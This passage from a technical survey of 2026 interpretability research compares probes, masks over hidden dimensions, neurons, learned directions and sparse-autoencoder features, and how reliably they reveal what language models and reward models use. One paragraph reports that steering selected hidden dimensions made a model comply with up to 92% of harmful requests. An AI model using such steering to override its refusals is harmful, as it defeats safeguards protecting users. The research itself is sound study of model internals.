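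Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much this matters for a probe that detects truth. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to label each one "True" or "False" incorrectly. A linear probe on the hidden state at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98).

They studied the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a direction in the hidden state and an activation that varies with the input. They ranked all 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature's activation. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though this is more than the two or three expected by chance.

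They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The shared set contains features near the top of both rankings. The learned mask is a soft gate with an L1 penalty, trained to reproduce the probe's output from as few features as possible. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in probe reading |
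|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared set | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the sensitivity ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features that best matched the probe changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing the shared set did, but flipped only half as many answers. Removing the shared set was also the smaller edit, taking away 5.7% of the hidden state's length compared with 13.9% for the probe's top features, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips weren't a sign that it had broken down.

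The result held on new statements, but with a smaller gap. Tiwari and colleagues selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, while removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

The learned mask did best even though its training involved no interventions, which is encouraging for gates trained on prediction. Removing its 16 features flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%. The probe ranking uses only a feature's direction, so it can favour features that are rarely active, whereas the mask also depends on their activations. But the mask was trained on activations from the whole set of prompts, so it probably wasn't tested on new statements.

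Most answers didn't flip under any of these interventions. Larger shared sets flipped more answers up to a point, with 96 features flipping 31%. With all 126, the share fell to 10% because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Removing a whole set can therefore have little effect even when the set contains strong causes.

In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the features control the answer. But the direction of the flips is harder to interpret than these counts suggest, because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, which left few "False" answers to change. The flips affected 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers.

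*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) found a different kind of mismatch in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. It used a probe to select a group of the model's heads based on a signal inside them. Interfering with that signal changed the model's loss by at most 0.16 nats (the natural-log unit for prediction error), while removing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads mattered, but mostly not through the signal that led to their selection. A kept dimension could likewise affect a choice for reasons unrelated to why the gate kept it.

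### How often does a predicted effect fail?

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared effects predicted from probes with the effects of real interventions. They used four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. For each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, they used a probe to relate the feature's strength at the last token to the log-probability of the answer. They then used the slope to predict how removing the feature would change that log-probability.

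They compared this with a prediction based on the model's gradient, which they call the intervention attribution:

predicted effect = average over inputs of Σ_i (change in h_i) × (∂F / ∂h_i),

where F is the model's output and the sum runs over every coordinate that the intervention changes. One backward pass per input is enough to compute it. In the toy scorer, replacing dimension 1 of document A with its average changes A's score by (1.33 − 3) × 2 = −3.33. This is exact because the scorer is linear, but for a real model it is an approximation that works best for small changes.

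The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign when a single feature was removed. "Missed by the probe" is the share of features for which the probe predicted almost no effect but the gradient predicted a larger one.

| Model | Gradient right | Probe right | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
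| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probes did worse than a coin flip partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. They read only the last token, and almost all of the features they missed were never active there but could affect the answer from earlier positions. This may not explain everything, since the Llama probe missed few features and was still usually wrong. However, the Llama results cover only 23 combinations of feature and task.

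Even when a probe reads the right position, it can predict the output from a coordinate that doesn't cause it. Guo and colleagues give an example with two coordinates that are always equal, in a model whose output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate has no effect on the output. A gate trained to predict the output could keep either one.

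They prove more generally that if the hidden state never varies in a certain direction across the observed inputs, no statistic computed from those inputs and the model's outputs can determine what would happen if someone pushed it in that direction. In their tests, nearly all of a typical edit pointed in such directions, partly because they analysed groups of at most eleven similar prompts, and eleven points can vary in at most ten directions.

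Guo and colleagues also used each method to select up to ten features per task, then removed those features on new prompts. For every model and task, removing the set selected by gradient-based attribution had a larger effect than removing the sets selected by correlation or probe coefficients.

This is compatible with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that the features at the top of their sensitivity ranking flipped few answers, because that ranking used only the size of the gradient. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the change that the intervention makes. Removing a feature that is rarely active changes almost nothing, however sensitive the model would be to it.

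The same calculation would take little compute as a first check on an after-the-fact gate. A researcher could predict the effect of replacing each dimension, kept or dropped, with its average. If many dropped dimensions had larger effects than the kept ones, the mask would be a poor guide to what the model uses. The most important cases would still need a real intervention, because the approximation fails for large edits. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their maximum observed activation, most of the predictions were off by more than half.

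### A top-32 mask that changes a model's answer

In the best positive example, researchers selected attention heads instead of hidden dimensions. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models a prompt with ten labelled words. In some runs, they added a vector associated with a concept to the hidden state at one of the words. The model had to name the position of the change or answer "none". The text was the same in every case, so the model could only answer correctly by detecting the change in its hidden states.

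One top-k mask was trained to induce reports of a disturbance, and another to suppress them. The inducing mask replaces the outputs of selected heads in an undisturbed run with their outputs from a disturbed run, and the suppressing mask does the reverse. Both masks are trained using these interchange interventions while the model stays frozen.

Training uses the model's preference for naming a position,

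P = τ log( (1/10) Σ_j e^(o_j/τ) ) − o_none,

where o_j is the logit for position j and τ = 0.1. This is close to the largest position logit minus the logit for "none". The inducing mask minimises −log σ(P) and the suppressing mask minimises −log(1 − σ(P)), where σ is the sigmoid function.

The gate has one logit per head and no Gumbel noise. It uses a straight-through estimator with a sigmoid as the soft mask, and its temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1 by a constant factor per step.

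With k = 32, both masks had large effects on new concepts and new words. In the table, "before" is the run that receives the swapped outputs, and "target" is the run that supplies them.

| Model | Measure | Before | After swapping 32 heads | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | "None" answers | 37.7% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Positions named | 10.6% | 41.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "None" answers | 25.3% | 60.7% | 62.8% |
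| Llama 3.1 8B | Positions named | 37.2% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | "None" answers | 23.8% | 80.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Positions named | 12.2% | 62.6% | 76.2% |

Suppressing reports closed 85% to 94% of the gap to the target run, and inducing them closed 60% to 86%. Switching off hallucination neurons had much smaller effects, barely larger than those of switching off random ones. The masks also worked with other labels for the words. Zou and colleagues trained them with the digits 0 to 9 in order, but the figures above are averages over six sets of labels, including letters and shuffled digits.

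They compared each mask with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The trained masks began to do clearly better than the random sets only somewhere between k = 16 and k = 32, whereas the selected neurons in the earlier studies had their largest advantage at small sizes. This is probably because swapping only a few heads has little effect, whichever heads they are.

Random sets from the same layers control for depth, but not for how active the selected units are. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of neurons in audio-language models, controls for both. For its most effective masks, it draws 20 further sets with the same number of neurons in each layer and similar activity. It also points out that with only two possible answers, any set of neurons that shifts the decision will seem to favour one of them. An effect in the expected direction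 is therefore weak evidence without such controls.

Zou and colleagues also tested what the 32 selected heads do. Swapping heads one at a time had shown that one or two heads in a later layer affect which position the model names. In an undisturbed run, they replaced the 32 heads' outputs with those from a run disturbed at one position, and the later heads' outputs with those from a run disturbed at another. The models named the later heads' position in 38% to 40% of runs and the 32 heads' position in only 3% to 5%. The 32 heads therefore mainly affect whether the model reports a disturbance, not where. The training of the inducing mask encouraged this division because it fixed the later heads' attention on the correct position.

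These results show that the 32 heads have a strong causal effect as a group, but not that every head matters or that the set is unique. The inducing and suppressing masks shared 16 to 18 heads, well above the five to eight expected by chance, but about half of each mask still differed. Some difference is reasonable because the masks served opposite purposes.

Swapping 32 heads also changes far more than 32 dimensions. Each head in Llama 3.1 8B outputs 128 numbers, so the mask swaps 4,096 numbers, as many as one of the model's hidden states contains.

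## Does a single hidden dimension mean anything?

A few hidden dimensions seem to respond to one topic or one kind of word. But most of the recent evidence that single units are meaningful is about neurons, and a neuron adds to the hidden state along a direction that can involve every dimension. When researchers have compared single dimensions with learned directions, the directions have usually done better.

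### Turning the axes

Suppose a network gives each document a hidden state with two dimensions, r − n and r + n, where r is the document's relevance and n is how much longer than average it is. The scorer adds the two dimensions, which gives 2r, so it ranks documents by relevance alone.

| Document | r | n | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
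| F | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Relevance lies along the direction (1, 1), so a gate with k = 1 can't keep it. Such a gate ranks document F first if it keeps dimension 1 and document E first if it keeps dimension 2. The gate must keep both dimensions to rank document D first, and then we can't tell from the mask whether the scorer uses relevance or length.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals √2 r, and (h₂ − h₁)/√2, which equals √2 n. The same rotation changes the scorer's weights from (1, 1) to (√2, 0). Every score stays the same, but a gate with k = 1 can now keep the first coordinate and rank all three documents correctly.

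The same holds in any number of dimensions. For a rotation matrix R, a weight vector w and a hidden state h,

(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h,

because rotations preserve lengths and angles. A linear scorer therefore makes the same choices whichever axes the network uses, while the gate's mask depends on them. A rotation can also make things worse. If a feature lies along one of 4,096 axes, a random rotation spreads it over all of them, leaving about 1/64 of its size in each. A gate that kept 32 random dimensions would then keep less than 1% of the feature's squared length.

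Engineers can rotate the hidden state of many language models without changing their outputs, apart from rounding. They move RMSNorm's per-dimension factors into the neighbouring weights, then rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the hidden state. After the rotation, a given dimension, such as dimension 1,874, no longer holds what it held before.

### Three features in two dimensions

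Rotation helps in the example because there are two features at right angles and two axes to put them on. With superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Three features can share two dimensions if they point in directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The hidden state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the hidden state with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off at zero removes the two false ones. If the first two are active at that strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the cut-off leaves the two correct features at half strength. If all three are active at that strength, the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as when none are active. The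 scheme therefore works well only for features that are rarely active together.

Dimension 1 responds to all three features. A gate that keeps only this dimension makes the second and third features indistinguishable, and a gate that keeps only dimension 2 loses the first feature. No rotation can fix this, because there are three features and only two axes.

Anthropic's work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet builds on the hypotheses that networks represent concepts as directions and store many of these directions in superposition. If both are true of the hidden state that feeds a scorer, a typical dimension mixes many concepts, so a few selected dimensions won't correspond to just a few concepts.

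### Why neurons might line up with features

Neurons differ from hidden dimensions because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. One such function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees as above, you get (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Rotating back still gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0), so rotating the axes at this point changes what the network computes.

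When an activation function acts on each neuron separately, researchers say the neurons form a privileged basis. A feature with its own neuron can switch on and off without disturbing other features, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training. No such function acts on each dimension of the hidden state passed between layers, so this effect is much weaker there.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of unit in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units that account for the model's choice between verb forms, such as "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They rated each unit's effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top-rated units, replaced the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference remained on 40 new pairs.

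Sets of neurons could be about 100 times smaller than sets of dimensions from the feed-forward layers' outputs. Each output is a linear combination of that layer's neurons, so later layers receive the same information either way, but it is more spread out across the output dimensions. With a better way of rating units, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost the whole preference.

Arora and colleagues suggest the privileged basis as the explanation but didn't test it directly. The selected units also came from different layers, with the top-rated output dimensions mostly in the last two and the neurons spread more evenly through the model.

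### Dimensions with extreme values

The axes of the hidden state aren't completely arbitrary, though. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) measured the average size of each of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 hidden dimensions on high school biology questions. The largest averaged 115, and the mean over all dimensions was 1.17. If the axes had no special role, you would expect a component that large to be spread across all the dimensions, with only about 2.4 in each.

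A likely cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each parameter. The result of training can therefore depend on the axes even when the network's architecture doesn't.

Roh and colleagues set one dimension at a time to zero at every layer and tested the model on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each subject, they ranked the dimensions by how much accuracy fell. The table gives averages over subjects.

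| Dimension removed | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Most damaging | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| Second | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Tenth | 52.4% | 69.0% |
| Hundredth | 54.3% | 72.0% |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the damage. Each subject had only 50 test questions, so one question is worth two points, and picking the worst of thousands of dimensions on those same questions partly selects drops that are due to chance. But the largest effects are real. When Roh and colleagues instead ranked dimensions by average size on separate questions, removing the top one lowered Gemma's score by 11.4 points. In Qwen, removing each of the top two lowered the score by 38 and 50 points respectively, while removing the fifth lowered it by only 0.2.

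A large drop in accuracy doesn't show that a dimension holds knowledge about the subject. Suppose one dimension is 115 and the other 2,303 are all 1.2. The large one makes up 80% of the vector's squared length, so setting it to zero makes every other dimension 2.2 times as large after RMSNorm. This could disrupt the model whatever the dimension represents. Qwen's 22% accuracy is below the 25% that guessing would give, which also suggests a general breakdown. Replacing the dimension's value with its average would be a better test.

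To find out what the large dimensions mean, Roh and colleagues looked at the words on which each one had its highest values in Gemma.

| Dimension | Words with the highest values |
|---|---|
| 334 | "biology", "Krebs", "cellular" in a biology question; "mathematics", "probability", "integers" in a maths question |
| 2106 | "ATP", "respiration", "phosphorylation" in a question about cells; "acids", "fatty", "glycerol" in one about lipids |
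| 1068 | "the", "is", "to" |
| 1645 | "Answer", "questions", "must" |

Dimension 2106 is the most convincing example. In the biology questions, 73 of the 100 tokens with its highest values were biological terms, while in the maths questions most were general words.

Dimension 334 is harder to interpret. Its highest value by far, over 2,000, is on the token that opens every text, although Roh and colleagues describe the dimension as a marker of the subject and topic. Its value on "biology" is 147, not far above its average of 115 over whole biology questions, and "school" and "questions" also rank high. In dimension 535, the opening token scores 932 and no other token in the biology questions scores above 16.

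A dimension's highest values can also be the wrong ones to look at. Roh and colleagues link dimension 1046 to numbers and symbols, but in one geometry question its highest value was 0.4, on the digit 2, and the next highest was negative. The other tokens ranked "most active" were therefore only the least negative, and the dimension's large negative values may have a different meaning.

Some evidence suggests that the large dimensions do specialise. Removing the fifth-largest dimension for a subject lowered Gemma's score on that subject by 3.4 points, while removing the fifth-largest dimension for a randomly chosen other subject lowered it by 1.9. The largest dimensions often rank high for several subjects, and dimension 334 ranks first for both biology and maths.

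Roh and colleagues also used the large dimensions for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change a model's behaviour. On MMLU, steering only those dimensions raised Gemma's accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while steering all dimensions raised it by 1.5. The restricted version did better in 34 subjects, worse in five and equally well in 18. These results use the best settings found for each method, which favours the restricted version because it has one more setting to adjust, the number of dimensions.

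In a second experiment, they steered a model towards complying with harmful requests. This worked for up to 92% of requests when they steered the selected 13% of dimensions, 84% when they steered all of them, and less than 60% when they steered a random 13%. The selected dimensions clearly matter as a group, but there are hundreds of them, and steering them together could work even if no single one had a meaning of its own.

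### The case for readable neurons

Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought single neurons weren't readable either. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using a smaller model and older tools.

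Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that branch out into related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these were unrelated inputs stored together to save space.

The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

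A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron tested in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With these descriptions, another model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

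The simulation result is the strongest because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Telling activating text from random text is an easier test, since a vague description of the topic may be enough.

Tigges and colleagues also found that only the strongest activations matter much. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 other open models need per token to keep the increase in loss that small. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to explain even if their neurons are readable, because more neurons matter at once.

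Neurons can also look more coherent when judged by their output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read each neuron's contribution to the hidden state. The J-lens is a way to identify which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

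One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. The 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so a neuron could still have different meanings on different occasions.

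Readable neurons would also be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

None of this makes hidden dimensions readable. As Shone and Dunlap explain, a neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector to the hidden state. That vector generally has non-zero entries in all d dimensions. The value of dimension i therefore includes

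Σ_j W_ij a_j,

where a_j is the activation of neuron j, W_ij is the entry for dimension i in that neuron's vector, and the sum runs over all the neurons in the layers so far. In the two-dimensional example, relevance and length could each have a perfectly clean neuron, one writing along (1, 1) and the other along (−1, 1), and both dimensions would still mix the two.

If neurons are easier to interpret than hidden-state dimensions, a gate could be placed on the neurons of the last feed-forward layer instead. However, that gate wouldn't cover everything that reaches the scorer, because the hidden state also carries whatever the attention heads and earlier layers have added to it.

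### Masks on dimensions, components and learned directions

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, provides the best direct comparison of hidden dimensions with other units. It tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

The test uses two questions with the correct answer in different positions and different letters labeling the options. The researchers copy the selected part of the hidden state from the second question into the first. If that part holds only the correct answer's position, the model should pick the option at that position in the first question and give the first question's letter for it. If it holds the answer letter itself, the model should give the second question's correct letter. The score is the percentage of copies that produce the predicted output.

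Mueller and colleagues used desiderata-based masking, which trains a mask on the results of such swaps, to select among three kinds of unit: raw hidden dimensions, principal components (the directions in which hidden states vary most) and features of publicly available SAEs. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own directions, and swapped the full hidden state as a baseline.

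The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns use science questions and simple questions about colours. The third is about which country a city is in, and the last is about the digit carried in two-digit addition.

| Unit | Answer position, science | Answer position, colours | Country | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (DAS) | 74 (84) | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
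| Raw dimensions | 69 (82) | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 72 (83) | 53 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 55 (67) | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Full hidden state | 47 (72) | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

Raw dimensions did about as well as or better than principal components, and they beat SAE features in all four columns. Learned directions did best. The order was similar for Gemma 2 2B, except on addition, where no method did better than chance.

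The comparison partly favours DAS, because it used the variable to construct its units, whereas the other methods used it only to select from existing ones. Raw dimensions had the same disadvantage as SAE features but scored higher, so they have some value. The masks were trained to maximise the score rather than to reach a particular k, so a good score doesn't show that a few dimensions were enough.

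A good score also doesn't show that any single dimension is meaningful. If a variable is encoded along a direction that combines several dimensions, a mask can still capture it by selecting all of them, as long as nothing else important changes along with it.

The 2026 ontology study by Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, in which learned directions also beat masks over dimensions, points the same way.

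### Rotating before gating

DAS learns a small set of directions at right angles to each other. If U is the matrix with these directions as its columns, a swap changes the hidden state to

h′ = h_base + U Uᵀ (h_source − h_base).

This replaces the part of the base hidden state that lies along the learned directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts U so that the frozen model gives the predicted output. A mask over dimensions is the special case in which every column of U is a coordinate axis.

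In the two-dimensional example, DAS could learn the direction (1, 1)/√2. Copying the component along it from document E to document D changes D from (2, 4) to (1, 3). This gives D the same relevance as E, 2, and leaves its length at 1. Copying only dimension 1 would give (−1, 4), with a relevance of 1.5 and a length of 2.5, values that neither document has.

A gate could use the same idea by rotating the hidden state, keeping k of the new coordinates and rotating back:

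s = f(Rᵀ(m * Rh)).

But learning the rotation R requires a more careful training goal. For any task and any linear scorer, R can turn the scorer's weight vector onto the first axis, and the gate can then reproduce every score exactly by keeping only that coordinate. The coordinate is just the score in different units, so the mask explains nothing. Good accuracy at small k is therefore no longer evidence that the gate has found a meaningful dimension.

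DAS avoids this shortcut by requiring the selected part to change one variable without changing the others, which the score itself can't do. A researcher could also prevent the shortcut by fixing the rotation before training the gate, for example with principal components. But the directions in which hidden states vary most may not be the ones the choice depends on, and principal components brought little benefit in MIB.

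Learned directions have two further problems. First, U Uᵀ stays the same if you rotate the learned directions among themselves, so a swap can identify the space they span but not the individual directions. Labeling each of DAS's directions separately would be a mistake unless some other test distinguishes them. Second, a full rotation of 4,096 dimensions is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers, while a fixed gate has 4,096 logits. The rotation can therefore fit accidents of the training data much more easily, so tests on new inputs matter more.

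### How to test a meaning

To interpret a unit, researchers usually start by collecting the texts on which it has its highest values, then have a person or a language model write a label that fits them. This is quick, but people easily find themes in a handful of examples, so the label may be misleading. The method also ignores moderate and negative values, which is a serious omission for hidden dimensions because they are almost never zero.

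An intruder test checks whether a unit's examples belong together before anyone writes a label. A person reads, say, four texts on which the unit has high values and one on which it doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If people do much better than that, the examples have something in common, though it may be superficial, such as a shared word.

Other tests score the label by how well it predicts the unit's values on new text. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied four of them, all of which use a language model as the judge:

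- In simulation, the judge predicts the unit's value on each token from the label. The score is the correlation with the real values.
- In detection, it decides which texts activate the unit.
- In fuzzing, it decides whether marked tokens within a text are the ones that activate the unit.
- In purity, it rates how well texts fit the label, and the score is higher if the unit's highest values fall on the texts that fit.

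They applied these tests to about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

where "within" means how much the same feature's score varies when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

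| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

Drawing different examples from the same collection changed the scores so much that they hardly distinguished one feature from another. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as random sets would. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the label's wording changed (0.24 and 0.27).

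Some dependence on the text collection is reasonable, because Wikipedia may contain nothing that activates a feature for programming terms. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, two general collections of mostly web text.

Average scores were much steadier. Pythia's average detection score ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69 across four collections. It is therefore safer to claim that a gate's 32 dimensions score higher as a group than to claim that dimension 1,874 is one of the clearest.

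These results concern SAE features, which are zero on most tokens. Hidden dimensions may well be harder to score, because someone has to decide how large a value counts as active and whether positive and negative values should have separate labels.

Labels based on activating text can also miss what a unit does. The automatic description of the neuron that promotes "John" doesn't include the name. Arora and colleagues found a similar problem with a neuron in their verb circuit. Its automatic labels referred to a Portuguese word and "direct references to objects or concepts", but the example texts showed that its negative activations distinguished plural subjects in English. A label for a gated dimension should therefore also predict how the model's choice changes when someone changes the dimension's value.

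To test whether the hidden state's axes are meaningful, researchers can label and score random directions using the same method, texts and judge as for the kept dimensions. They would need to repeat this over several random draws and compare the average scores with those of the kept dimensions. If the random directions score just as well, the labels give no reason to prefer the hidden state's own axes.

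## Are units built to be sparse easier to interpret?

By most measures, units built to be sparse are easier to interpret. Units that are usually zero tend to get clearer labels, and smaller sets of them can control a behaviour. But some of these measures improve automatically when units are rarely active, so it isn't clear that sparsity makes the units easier to understand.

A gate can get sparse units from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted to an existing model, or from a network trained under a top-k limit so that most of its own units are zero.

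### Gating features instead of dimensions

A top-k SAE computes

z = TopK(W(h − b)),

where h is the hidden state, b is a learned offset and W has one row per feature. The dot product of a row with h − b gives that feature's reading. The SAE keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds h by adding up one output direction per feature, each multiplied by its reading. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close to h as possible. The top-k step is therefore an input-dependent gate, but one that learns to reconstruct the hidden state, not to make a choice.

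This can undo superposition. In the earlier example, three features shared two dimensions by pointing 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is active, at strength 2, the hidden state is (−1, 1.73). An SAE that had learned the three directions would get readings of −1, 2 and −1, and with k = 1 it would correctly keep only the second feature.

The hard part is learning the right directions. In the MIB benchmark, SAE features were no better than raw dimensions at locating the variables a model uses.

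### Scoring answers with SARM

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose scorer receives only SAE features. They started from Llama 3 models:

1. They trained a top-k SAE on hidden states from halfway through the model, using only the last token of each sentence. For the 8B model, the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and the SAE has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.
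2. They removed the layers above the SAE and attached a linear scorer to the features.
3. They froze the SAE's encoder, then trained the scorer and the layers below the SAE on 80,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

An answer's score is r = Σ w_i z_i, where w_i is the scorer's weight for feature i. Training minimises −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected answer's. Because the scorer is linear, each feature contributes exactly w_i z_i to the score, as each dimension did in the toy scorer.

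After training, GPT-4o labelled the features from texts that activated them. The weights in the table are in ten-thousandths.

| Feature | Label | Weight | Texts that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.0 | A chemistry calculation; advice on reusable code |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.1 | A warning about requests for private data; an offer of further help |
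| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A joke about nationalities in a bar; advice on using aliases |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Instructions for deleting evidence of hacking |

The signs make sense, but some labels are imprecise. An offer of further help has little to do with ethics, and the sentence about reusable code also appears among the examples for another feature, "General advice".

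On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones, the version built from the 8B model scored 73.6. The best dense 8B model that Zhang and colleagues compared it with scored 71.8, according to the public leaderboard. They didn't train a dense scorer on the same half of the same model, so it's unclear how much the SAE helped. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4. The drop is real but small for a layer that started with no learned features, presumably because the rest of the network adapted to it.

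The same kind of adaptation makes the feature labels harder to trust. The layers below the SAE learn which features to activate, and the choice of 192 features out of 65,536 can carry almost 1,900 bits. Training could turn a feature for calculations into a general signal for "good answer", and its label would still fit most of the examples that activate it most strongly.

A person would also have to check up to 192 contributions for each score. Fewer may be enough, since in a version built from a 3B model, lowering the number of active features from 240 to 48 reduced the score only from 62.9 to 62.0.

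Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. Changing a weight in a linear scorer always changes the scores of answers that activate the feature, so the result shows only which answers activated it. These were mainly the safe answers, even though the benchmark was different from the one used to select the feature.

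### Scoring along feature directions

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the language model frozen and used a published SAE. Their main experiments used layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and about 1,000 training pairs per task. They counted how often each SAE feature was active on preferred and on rejected answers, then kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. A small network with one hidden layer then turned 256 numbers, one per feature, into a score.

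Those numbers are dot products between the original hidden state and the features' output directions, not the feature activations. The table shows how often the scorer put the preferred answer first with this input and with three others.

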